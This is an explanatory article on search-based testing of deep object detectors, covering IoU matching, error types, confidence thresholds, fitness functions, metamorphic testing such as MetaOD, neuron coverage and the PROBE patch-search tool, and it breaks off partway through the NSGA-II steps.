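# Search-based testing of deep object detectors: how it works, what it assumes and which failures it finds

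## Object detectors, their errors and the idea of testing by search

Search-based testing is a way to find images on which an object detector fails. An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns labelled boxes around the objects it finds. Driver-assistance systems rely on detectors to brake for pedestrians, and other detectors count apples in orchards or warn blind people of obstacles on the pavement. In a search-based test, an optimisation algorithm produces images (or descriptions of scenes, which a simulator turns into images), runs the detector on them and uses the results to choose what to try next. Testers hope to find failures that a fixed collection of photographs would miss because the images that cause them are rare or absent.

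Software engineers were searching for inputs that make a program execute a particular statement or branch long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Testing a detector is different because its output can be wrong by degrees and its failures can't be traced to a line of code.

### From an image to a list of boxes

A detection usually consists of a box, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The score ranks boxes, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of such boxes are right. Networks often produce many overlapping boxes around each object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The operator then picks a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores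 below it.

To grade what remains, a tester needs ground truth, meaning the boxes that a human annotator has drawn around the real objects or that a simulator supplies along with the picture. A prediction almost never coincides with these pixel for pixel, so testers measure overlap by the intersection over union, or IoU. For a predicted box *b* and a true box *g*,

IoU(*b*, *g*) = area(*b* ∩ *g*) / area(*b* ∪ *g*).

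IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, a pedestrian's true box might be 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box might be the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes then share an area 80 pixels wide and 200 high, which is 16,000 pixels. Each box covers 20,000 pixels, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, and the IoU is 16,000/24,000 ≈ 0.67.

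Whether 0.67 is good enough is a matter of convention. Most evaluations require 0.5, so the box passes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, sets the limit at 0.7 because a safety-critical system needs a more exact position, and the same box fails. The same shift also lowers the score more for a small box than for a large one. The large box can shift 33 pixels sideways before it falls below 0.5, whereas the box around a distant pedestrian only 10 pixels wide falls below 0.5 after a shift of 4 pixels (6/14 = 0.43).

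The usual matching procedure, described by Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, takes boxes from highest to lowest confidence. It matches each box to the real object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5, and counts the box as correct. Any further box on the same object is a false detection, as is a box whose IoU is below 0.5 with every object. Real objects left without a box count as missed. If there are several classes, the labels must also match. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, chooses between competing boxes by overlap instead of confidence. The two rules can differ on which of two boxes on one pedestrian is correct, but seldom on whether the detector found the pedestrian.

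### Four kinds of error

Matching reveals two basic kinds of error, missed detections and false detections. Many of these are, more specifically, misclassifications or mislocalisations. Bolya and colleagues use the table's limits of 0.5 and 0.1 as defaults.

| Kind of error | Condition | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No box of the object's class reaches IoU 0.5 with it | One missed |
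| False detection | The box matches no real object of its class | One false |
| Misclassified detection | The box reaches IoU 0.5 with an object of another class | One false, and one missed unless another box finds the object |
| Mislocalised detection | The class is right, but the best IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5 | One false, and one missed unless another box finds the object |

A detector that draws a perfect box around a cyclist but labels it "pedestrian" makes one mistake that counts as two errors, a missed cyclist and a false detection of a pedestrian. Bolya and colleagues divide errors more finely into six types, with separate types for duplicate boxes and for boxes that have both the wrong class and a poor position. This division is still in use. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) applies it to blood-smear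 images with the same limits.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct the position of a tumour that the detector has found, while a robot arm that reaches slightly to one side drops the object. The error names also describe only the detector's output. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), the errors that TIDE labels as localisation errors came mainly from the part of the network that classifies objects, so a misplaced box does not show that the box-drawing part is at fault.

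### What the confidence threshold trades away

Raising the confidence threshold removes boxes, some of them correct. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the effect on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. YOLOv12-X, a large general-purpose detector, missed 5.5% of them at a threshold of 0, 18.9% at 0.25, 27.5% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, in a version its developers had trained specifically for pedestrians, missed only 1.2% at 0 and 10.8% at 0.75.

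A low threshold leads to more false detections. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports results at the very low threshold of 0.05. The small detector YOLO11n found 1,465 apples and missed 46, but it also produced 920 boxes that matched no apple. Another detector, RT-DETR-L, found 97% of the apples but made 5,061 false detections, so fewer than one in four of its boxes was right.

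The trade-off between misses and false detections looks harsher for a car. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) considered clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the braking distance they calculated for 30 km/h. For each of 44 pedestrian detectors, they found the threshold at which it missed the fewest of these people. At those thresholds, even the best result was 0.48 "ghost" detections per image, or about one in every two images. A ghost detection is a false pedestrian with no real person nearby. Seven of the 44 detectors missed one of the 348 nearby pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) separately counts objects with no detection above 0.1, since adjusting the threshold later cannot recover them.

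False alarms and missed objects are seldom equally serious. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) present a collection of street images for warning pedestrians of obstacles. They note that a false alarm gives the user a needless vibration, whereas a missed obstacle is one the user walks into. A threshold that balances the two errors well may also stop doing so when the weather changes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned their thresholds once, on ordinary data, and then used them in changed conditions such as fog, where neither can guarantee a miss rate. A count of failures therefore means little unless the tester also states the threshold and the IoU limit.

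### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and bugs

When a detector misses a pedestrian, often nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers such hazards, which arise even though the electronics and software have no faults in the ordinary sense.

The ISO standard's central term is the functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a flaw in what the developers asked for. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification leaves it out. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the limited range of a sensor. Either one contributes to hazardous behaviour only when a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In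 ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever caused the confusion, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in telling signs from vehicles.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, apply these terms to object detectors. If developers choose a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on, that is an insufficiency of specification. If the detector finds too few obstacles within that range, it has a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything that helps to hide it from the detector, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They add a caution that matters for any test on single images. One missed frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but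 a run of missed frames on the approach to an obstacle can end in a collision.

ISO calls a triggering condition *potential* until someone has established that it can initiate the harmful reaction. The images that a search finds are at first only potential triggering conditions, and the tester still has to infer the insufficiency behind them.

Unlike a detector's error, a software bug means that the program departs from its specification, and a programmer can usually trace the wrong output to a line of code, change the line and run the test again. Neither checking against a specification nor tracing the error to a line works for a detector. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report the view that nobody can fully specify a perception system except by defining its training set, so nobody can fully verify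 it and testing stays incomplete. Gauerhof, in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes a missing link between requirements and lines of code, because training has distributed what the network has learned about pedestrians over its numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to "recognise people in dark coats". The distinction between bugs and functional insufficiencies is not perfectly sharp, since ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps them apart because they call for different measures.

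### Why a good average can hide an insufficiency

Developers usually sum up a detector's performance in one or two numbers. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve, averaged over all classes, is the mean average precision, the standard score in the field. This score combines every kind of error at every threshold.

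Failures in rare conditions barely change an aggregate score such as recall. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian who carries an umbrella at dusk, and one in a thousand pedestrians in the test set does so. These misses lower recall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the test set contains no such pedestrians, the failure does not affect recall.

Even common failures can vanish in the mean. Zandi and colleagues trained six small detectors on the same street images and obtained mean recalls between 0.867 and 0.889, a narrow band. Class by class the picture was far less even: the detectors found every dog, but on average only 66% of the dustbins. A shortage of examples does not explain this, since the training set held 1,351 dustbins and 633 dogs. Zandi and colleagues put it down to the varied look of dustbins from one city to another. (The test set had only 30 dogs and 45 dustbins,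 so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of counting.)

Recall is easy to break down by class because class labels come with the data, but other attributes take more work. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used annotated joint positions to calculate whether each pedestrian stood with legs together or apart. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv12-X missed pedestrians with legs together 12.1 percentage points more often than those with legs apart. Given the proportions in the data, the miss rates were roughly 26% and 14%, compared with 18.9% overall. A failure like this, which recurs across images that share a describable set of attributes, is a systematic error, and it goes unnoticed until someone thinks to check those attributes.

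The detector with the best average score can also be the wrong choice. Feifel and colleagues found that the usual benchmark for pedestrian detection consists largely of small figures in the background. When the researchers scored only misses of nearby pedestrians and counted ghosts as the false detections, the family of detectors that had come second on the benchmark came last. Gauerhof concludes more generally that a ranking of methods is not a safety argument, because the best method may still not be good enough, and one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the requirements that matter.

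### Testing as search

Where a fixed test set leaves such gaps, a tester can generate new inputs and steer them towards failures. Briand (2018) presents this as a search problem in *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*. For a detector, the problem has three parts. The search space is the set of all inputs the test can generate, usually defined by parameters and their ranges. In Briand's main example, a system that brakes for pedestrians, the parameters include rain or snow, fog, road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction. The fitness function guides the search by scoring how close each input comes to causing a failure, for instance by how little confidence the detector assigns to a real pedestrian. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether the output counts as a failure.

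The oracle has to fit the system under test. Briand describes a critical case in which the braking system detects the pedestrian with high certainty and brakes, but the car still hits the person at speed. An oracle for the detector alone would pass this case, even though the vehicle failed.

The simplest guided method is hill climbing. It starts from a random input, tries neighbouring inputs and moves to one with a better score, repeating this until no neighbour improves the score. It can easily stop at a local optimum, an input that scores better than its neighbours even though other inputs cause worse failures. A genetic algorithm reduces this risk by keeping many candidates at once.

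1. The tester writes each candidate scene as a list of values, say the distance of a pedestrian, the density of the fog, the height of the sun and the brightness of the clothing.
2. The algorithm draws a first population at random, perhaps 50 such lists.
3. A simulator renders each scene, the detector processes the image, and the fitness function scores the result. The oracle marks any failures, and the program stores them.
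4. The algorithm selects parents, giving candidates with better scores a better chance.
5. Crossover combines two parents into a child. From a pedestrian in dark clothes at 40 metres in light fog, and one in bright clothes at 15 metres in dense fog, it may produce a pedestrian in dark clothes at 40 metres in dense fog.
6. Mutation changes a few values of the child at random, for example by moving the pedestrian two metres.
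7. The children, often together with the best of the parents, form the next generation, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget of time or images runs out.

This loop doesn't require access to the inside of the network, but it assumes that scenes which resemble each other, or share values, tend to receive related scores. If a failure is isolated among scenes that the detector handles with full confidence, the scores can't guide the algorithm towards it, and finding it is mostly a matter of luck.

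A search can have several objectives. Briand's search for the braking system has three: the distance between the pedestrian and the car's field of view, the speed of the car at the collision, and the probability that the object in front is a pedestrian. One scene dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The scenes that no other scene dominates form the Pareto front, and the tester receives all of them instead of a single best scene.

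### Random, exhaustive and combinatorial testing

Random testing is one simpler alternative to guided search. The tester draws inputs from the search space without using earlier results. This is easy to set up but often misses failures that occupy a small part of the space. If failures fill one ten-thousandth of the space, 1,000 uniform random tests have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. However, random testing gives an unbiased estimate of how often the detector fails across the space. Guided search cannot do this directly because it concentrates its tests in regions where the detector is likely to fail.

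Exhaustive testing runs every combination in a finite search space. The tester must first reduce each continuous quantity to a few values, such as no, light, medium or dense fog. Six attributes with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and ten such attributes make more than a million. A complete run shows how the detector performs on every listed combination, but it doesn't test fog densities between the listed values.

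Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller subset, in which every combination of values of any *t* attributes occurs at least once. With *t* = 2 and three attributes of two values each (day or night, dry or rain, pedestrian standing or walking), four of the eight possible tests cover every pair of values: day, dry, standing; day, rain, walking; night, dry, walking; night, rain, standing. A detector that fails only on a pedestrian walking at night in the rain would pass all four. To be sure of including that case, the tester has to raise *t* to 3, which here means running all eight tests.

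## How a test decides that a detector has failed, and how badly

For every image a search tries, the test oracle decides whether the detector failed, and the fitness function gives a score used to choose which images to try next. Testers usually compute both from the same confidences and overlaps, so the two are easy to confuse, but the fitness score doesn't affect whether an image counts as a failure.

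Pass/fail verdicts alone guide a search poorly. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5 and a detector finds a pedestrian with confidence 0.88 in light fog, 0.71 in medium fog and 0.54 in dense fog. The oracle passes all three scenes. An algorithm that receives only verdicts has no basis for choosing one of them as a parent for new scenes, and it does no better than random testing until it happens on a first failure. If it also receives the confidences, it can keep the dense-fog scene, which came closest to failing, and try it with the pedestrian in darker clothing.

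McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, describe TM-EVO, a genetic algorithm that adds noise to photographs until the detector loses the objects in them. Its oracle records a failure when the detector finds nothing with a confidence above 0.9. Its fitness function, which the search minimises, is

fitness = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + *w*₃*M*₃.

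*M*₁ is the mean confidence of the objects, *M*₂ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the objects' boxes, and *M*₃ is a normalised distance between the changed image and the original. Lower scores are better, and the weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. At these weights, an untouched photograph with a mean confidence of 0.95 scores 0.095, while a failing image with a mean confidence of 0.5 and 30% of the object pixels changed scores at least 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. The passing image scores better because the function also penalises noise. After every ten generations without improvement, TM-EVO raises *w*₁ by 5% and lowers the other two weights by 5%, which gradually shifts the search towards failure.

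Because the oracle sets a confidence limit of 0.9, a detector that still reports every object at 0.85 fails, although it would have found them all at an ordinary threshold of 0.5. Yet a detector passes if it misses nine of ten pedestrians but reports the tenth at 0.95.

### Scores for missed and misplaced objects

The two basic scores for a detector appear in their plainest form in the work of Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, whose tool PROBE looks for small patches of colour that upset the detection of screws on laptops. For each real object *i*, the program takes the predicted box of the same class that has the highest IoU with it, and notes that box's confidence and IoU. If there is no such box, both values are zero. It then averages over the *n* real objects in the image:

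*f*₁ = (conf₁ + … + conf*ₙ*) / *n*

*f*₂ = (IoU₁ + … + IoU*ₙ*) / *n*

The search tries to make both as small as possible. A low *f*₁ points to missed objects and a low *f*₂ to misplaced ones.

For example, in a street image with one pedestrian and one cyclist, the detector might find the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 but miss the cyclist. Then *f*₁ = (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 and *f*₂ = (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.40. If the next candidate lowers the pedestrian's confidence to 0.7 without changing the box, *f*₁ falls to 0.35, so the search has made progress even though the detector still finds the pedestrian.

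However, a mean can't replace the oracle. An *f*₁ of 0.45 could also come from two objects that the detector found at 0.45 each, and neither would count as a miss at a threshold of 0.25. PROBE therefore applies separate thresholds after the search to sort the results into missed, misclassified, mislocalised and ambiguous detections (conflicting boxes for the same object).

The definition has another weakness in crowded scenes, because it sets no minimum overlap and lets one box count for two objects. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together and the detector draws a box around only the first, again with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8. If that box overlaps the second pedestrian with an IoU of 0.1, it is also the second pedestrian's best box of the right class. Then *f*₁ is 0.9 although the detector has missed a person, and only *f*₂, at 0.45, reflects the miss. Under the matching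 rule that Khoshkdahan and colleagues use, the second pedestrian would count as missed, because an object needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as found. A tester could add the same limit to the fitness function, but the score would then jump at 0.5 and the search would lose some of the gradual signal it depends on.

### Scores for false detections

Suppose the detector in the first example also reports a second pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.8, on an empty stretch of pavement. The scores *f*₁ and *f*₂ stay at 0.45 and 0.40, because both are averages over the real objects and the new box matches none of them. A search that uses only these scores will find such false detections only by chance.

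A search can accidentally find failures that its score does not reward. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, changed pixels in the right half of street photographs and looked for effects on the left. Their score takes each box in the detector's original output, finds the highest IoU it has with a box of the same class in the new output, and averages these values. A new box elsewhere does not change the score, but some of the pixel changes still made the detector report people who were not there, including one on the left of an image whose left half was untouched.

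To target false detections, the search needs a term computed from the predicted boxes. One simple choice is to maximize the highest confidence among boxes whose IoU with every real object is below 0.1. In the example, this term is 0.8. The 0.1 limit excludes boxes that are merely misplaced. The program should also read the boxes before the confidence threshold removes any. Otherwise, with a threshold of 0.5, a false detection whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.45 won't affect the term.

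In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) used one genetic search both to spoil the labels of correct boxes and to protect false ones. They had noticed that attacking only the correct box often fails, because a slightly worse box around the same object takes its place and counts as correct. Without any attack, two detectors had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.59 and 0.52. An earlier attack method lowered both to 0.31, and adding a term that rewards false boxes lowered them further, to 0.27 and 0.28, with about the same number of images tried. The gain is modest, and some of it is to be expected because mAP penalises false boxes.

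### Neuron coverage as guidance

All these scores measure error. Some testers have instead tried to guide the search by activity inside the network. They borrowed the idea from ordinary software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold. Testers hope that images which activate more neurons, or push them outside their usual range, will reveal behaviour that earlier tests missed. Computing coverage requires no labels, but it does require access to the network's internals.

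Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tested a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on 10,000 photographs of crowds. They drew random samples from another 5,000 held-out photographs and changed them in one of two ways. "Natural" changes altered brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness and also flipped, shifted, scaled and cropped the picture. Adversarial changes came from Daedalus, an attack that defeats non-maximum suppression so that the detector outputs many false boxes. A changed image counted as a failure if its average precision fell to 60% or less of the original's, or to 30% or less in a stricter version.

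In most of the runs, the researchers also required the changed image to achieve higher coverage than the original, using three coverage measures and one combination of them. For each run, they retrained the detector on the old training data plus the failures found. For each type of change, this gave eight models with the coverage requirement and two without. If higher coverage indicates especially informative failures, the eight should have improved more than the other two.

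| Failures used for retraining | Test images | Mean gain in mAP with coverage condition | Mean gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted (e.g. noise, blur) | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Adversarial changes | Clean | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |
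| Adversarial changes | Corrupted (e.g. noise, blur) | 35.93% | 36.38% |

The gains are relative to the original detector. The models without the coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. With only two such models per type, the differences may be chance, but they don't favour coverage. The original detector's results don't favour it either. Its mAP fell from 43% on clean images to 25% on corrupted ones, yet at the lowest activation limit the corrupted images activated slightly fewer neurons (63.7% against 64.8%).

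The experiment used coverage to filter failures, not to choose which photographs to change, so it does not show whether a search that pursued coverage would find more failures. Work on other networks gives little reason to expect that it would. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults found in 210 configurations of image classifiers and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that methods that follow the network's gradients find more defects than methods driven by coverage.

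The choice of coverage measure seems to affect mainly computing time. In *FuzzInsight* (2026), searches guided by one measure usually reached similar values on the others, but measures that ignore individual neurons were about 8.7 times faster to compute than plain neuron coverage. For a detector, a fall in confidence or overlap is a more direct signal of failure than any coverage measure.

### Where the truth comes from

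To compute confidence on a *real* object, the program needs the real objects' locations, which traditionally come from human annotators. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) calls this labour "human oracle cost". A search multiplies the labour, because 50 scenes over 100 generations make 5,000 new images. A search that only makes small changes to labelled photographs can keep the old labels, as PROBE does.

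Human labels also contain mistakes, which can mislead a search for false detections. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025) examined test sets that should contain no objects of the classes a detector has learned, and found such objects in some of the images. If a detector correctly finds a car in one of these images, the test counts it as a false detection. A fitness function that rewards false detections would therefore lead the search to these images.

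A simulator can label objects without extra work, because it has to compute each object's position to draw it. These labels are exact and complete, but they can include objects the camera can't see. If a child is hidden behind a parked lorry, for example, the oracle will record a miss unless the tester filters the labels by visibility.

The third source needs no labels. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers seldom make further use of a test that passes, and proposed deriving new tests from it. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for *x* and π − *x*, so a tester can compare the two outputs without knowing the right value. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. For a detector, a tester may require that a slightly darker copy of an image yields the same boxes, or that a mirror image yields mirrored boxes. *Metamorphic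 Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which tests models that locate people's joints, includes the simplest relation as a sanity check, that running the same image twice must give the same output. ORBIT, which searches with images from a generative model, also works without labels.

### MetaOD: inserting an object and comparing the outputs

The best-known metamorphic test for detectors is MetaOD, which Wang and Su presented in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (2020). They aimed it at commercial detectors, among others, and it needs only a detector's output. MetaOD assumes that adding an object to a picture should not change the detector's output for everything else. If a detector finds a man in a photograph, it should still find him after someone pastes a mobile phone beside him.

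1. MetaOD cuts objects out of existing photographs with a segmentation model, which traces their outlines, and collects them in a pool.
2. For each background photograph it selects an object that suits the scene, so that the result looks natural.
3. It inserts the object and runs the detector on the original and the new image.
4. It removes the boxes that belong to the inserted object and compares the rest with the original output. Any difference counts as an error.

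MetaOD searches for positions at which inserting an object produces an image where the relation does not hold. It moves the inserted object step by step towards the box of an object already in the image, and it refines the failing images it finds. Wang and Su borrowed from delta debugging, which programmers use to narrow down a failing input in small steps. Out of 292,206 synthetic images, 38,345 (about 13%) produced erroneous results. Because the procedure places objects where they are likely to cause errors, this figure does not estimate how often the detectors fail in ordinary use.

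In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (a different Wang) split the relation into three parts. After the insertion, the detector should still recognise the tested object, assign it the same class, and give its box a similar shape and position. They also turned the yes-or-no relation into a graded score. For each tested object, they made hundreds of images, typically 100 at each of five distances from the inserted object, and calculated the share that broke the relation. An object that fails in 60 of 500 images has a failure rate of 12%. This rate can be used as a fitness value, but computing it takes 500 runs of the detector, while mean confidence takes one.

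After inserting an object into a picture, MetaOD ignores that object, although its exact position is known. Two later tools use this position and also require the system to detect the inserted object correctly: *MultiTest* (2024), for systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), for vehicles that share their sensor data. The second also deletes objects and requires that the system no longer reports them.

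### False alarms and blind spots of the comparison

A broken relation does not prove an error. According to the descriptions of both tools, strict equality produces many false alarms because boxes drift by a few pixels whenever anything in the image changes. Testers therefore allow a tolerance, and the number of violations depends on its size. For one of the screw detectors that Isaku and colleagues tested, 17.8% of the harmless-looking changes shifted the confidence by more than 0.05, but only 7.3% shifted it by more than 0.10.

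The confidence threshold causes a similar problem. If a box's confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 removes it from the output, and the comparison counts a lost object even though the confidence barely changed. Wang and colleagues avoided such borderline cases by testing only objects with a score above 0.7, where the score is the predicted probability multiplied by the IoU with the true box. This excludes objects that the detector handles badly from the start.

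Some differences are improvements. Doan and colleagues found that their changes sometimes made a detector find an object it had missed or drop a false detection. An equality oracle flags both as failures. Their own score ignores the newly found object and rewards the search when the false detection disappears, because it treats the original output as correct.

An inserted object can also give the detector good reason to change its answer, for example if the pasted phone covers the man's face or a pasted lorry covers a car. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* objects more broadly that a synthetic image may not look real to a person, so a failure on it may not reflect the detector's ability. To address this, its method reconstructs vehicles in three dimensions from real photographs and places them in empty parts of the scene in correct perspective.

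More is known about the share of false alarms for language models than for detectors. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, comparable to a badly pasted object in an image. The percentage does not apply to images, but it suggests that testers should inspect a sample of violations before they report a count like 38,345.

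Metamorphic relations also miss errors. If a detector overlooks the same pedestrian before and after the insertion, the outputs agree and the test passes. This oracle therefore cannot detect a systematic error that is present in every version of a scene, whereas comparing the output with a label would reveal it.

### Invalid test images

A search that can change an image without constraint will produce images on which failure means nothing. For example, it can thicken the fog until the picture is uniformly grey, which gives *f*₁ a value of zero, its best possible score. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the domain. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog may look absurd and still be recognisable.

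One study used 220 human assessors and two automatic validators to assess images from five tools that generate tests for classifiers. The validators use a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the validators treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an image is invalid. They accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases. They had difficulty with complex images and with simple ones that differed from the training data but that people could still recognise.

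The second difficulty is that a validator of this kind may reject the rare scenes that a search should produce. An overturned lorry, for example, is perfectly visible to a person but unlike the training images. A strict filter removes meaningless failures, but it may also remove some of the important ones.

A valid image can also have the wrong label, for instance when changes to a handwritten 4 make it look like a 9. Riccio and Tonella found that the tools did not always preserve the original label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore has human assessors judge validity and label preservation separately, and counts only images that pass both checks.

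A test of a detector must decide for each object whether a miss counts as a failure. A sharp, realistic street scene may contain four visible pedestrians and a fifth who is hidden behind a van except for a shoe. The title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) gives a natural standard. Its converse is that a miss is not a failure if a person looking at the same image could not find the object either. Nobody can inspect every candidate during a search, so testers need substitutes, such as a minimum height in pixels or a minimum visible share of the object. Where to set these limits is a judgement, and changing them changes the number of failures.

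The filter has to act during the search, or most of the search time may be wasted on useless images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) tests a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and uses the mean IoU as the fitness value to minimise. Irrelevant images, such as those without cars, get a value of 2, and selection discards them because the mean IoU never exceeds 1. A detector test needs a similar rule for empty scenes, because *f*₁ and *f*₂ divide by the number of real objects and are undefined when there are none. Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead ran an acceptance test on each changed photograph and repeated the changes if the photograph had lost its meaning. They note a trade-off in setting such a test, because slight changes keep the picture recognisable but seldom cause a failure. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues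 used the fitness function to keep the noise low and left the question of whether people would notice it to future work.

The car can still hit a pedestrian whom nobody could see in the image. Such a scene doesn't measure the detector's performance, but it may reveal that the camera is inadequate or that the car is driving too fast for the fog. The tester should exclude such scenes from the detector's failure count and report them to whoever is responsible for the vehicle.

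## Searching for small changes to a real image that break detection

A tester with labelled photographs can start a search from one of them. The search alters the photograph slightly, keeps its labels and runs the detector again. If a slight change makes the detector miss an object that anyone can still see, the original photograph was close to causing a failure, even though the detector had detected its objects correctly.

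Isaku and colleagues developed PROBE for robots that refurbish old laptops at the Danish Technological Institute. To replace a screen, a robot arm with a camera has to find the screws, remove them and later put them back. If the detector misses a screw or confuses it with something else, the robot may leave the job unfinished or damage the laptop. The institute already flipped, blurred and brightened its training images to make the detectors less sensitive to such changes, but it had no systematic way to find which changes still caused failures.

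### A patch of colour in seven numbers

PROBE adds a single soft-edged patch of colour to a photograph. Seven numbers describe the patch:

*p* = (*x*, *y*, *r*, *σ*, Δ*B*, Δ*G*, Δ*R*)

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | Centre of the patch | Within the labelled boxes or a margin of 5 pixels around them |
| *r* | Radius | 8 to 80 pixels |
| *σ* | Spread of the colour from the centre | 0.15 to 0.80 times *r* |
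| Δ*B*, Δ*G*, Δ*R* | Change in blue, green and red | −48 to 48 each, on a scale from 0 to 255 |

For each pixel and each of the three colours, the program calculates

new value = old value + *m* × Δ

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 255. The factor *m* is 1 at the centre of the patch and falls with distance along a bell curve. If a pixel has a blue value of 120, Δ*B* is 40 and *m* is 0.5, the new value is 140. With the smallest spread, *m* is already below 0.01 halfway to the edge, so only a spot in the middle changes noticeably. With the largest spread it is still 0.82 there.

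Isaku and colleagues set these bounds after discussions with their industrial partners and used the same ones for every photograph. The 5-pixel margin allows for labels that are slightly off. Keeping the patch near the objects makes the search space much smaller, but PROBE then can't test whether a change in the background would disrupt detection.

The search minimises three objectives. The first two are the mean confidence and mean IoU on the real objects. The third keeps the patch small and faint:

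*f*₃ = (share of the image's pixels that the patch changes) × (strength of the change / 48)

The strength is the 95th percentile of the colour changes inside the patch, which is less sensitive to a few extreme pixels than the maximum. For example, in a 640 by 640 pixel image, a patch with a radius of 40 pixels covers about 5,000 of 409,600 pixels, or 1.2%. If its strength is 24, then *f*₃ = 0.012 × 24/48 = 0.006. A patch with half the area and twice the strength would have the same score.

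### How NSGA-II keeps a range of patches

The objectives conflict, since a fainter patch usually does less damage. TM-EVO combines its objectives in a weighted sum, so its designers have to decide how much lost confidence is worth how much noise. PROBE uses NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. NSGA-II needs no weights and returns many patches with different trade-offs between faintness and damage.

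1. The algorithm draws 40 patches at random within the bounds, and the program computes the three objectives for each.
2. It chooses parents by comparing patches two at a time. The patch with the better rank wins, and if the ranks are equal, the one with fewer similar patches around it wins.
3. Crossover and mutation turn the parents into 40 children.
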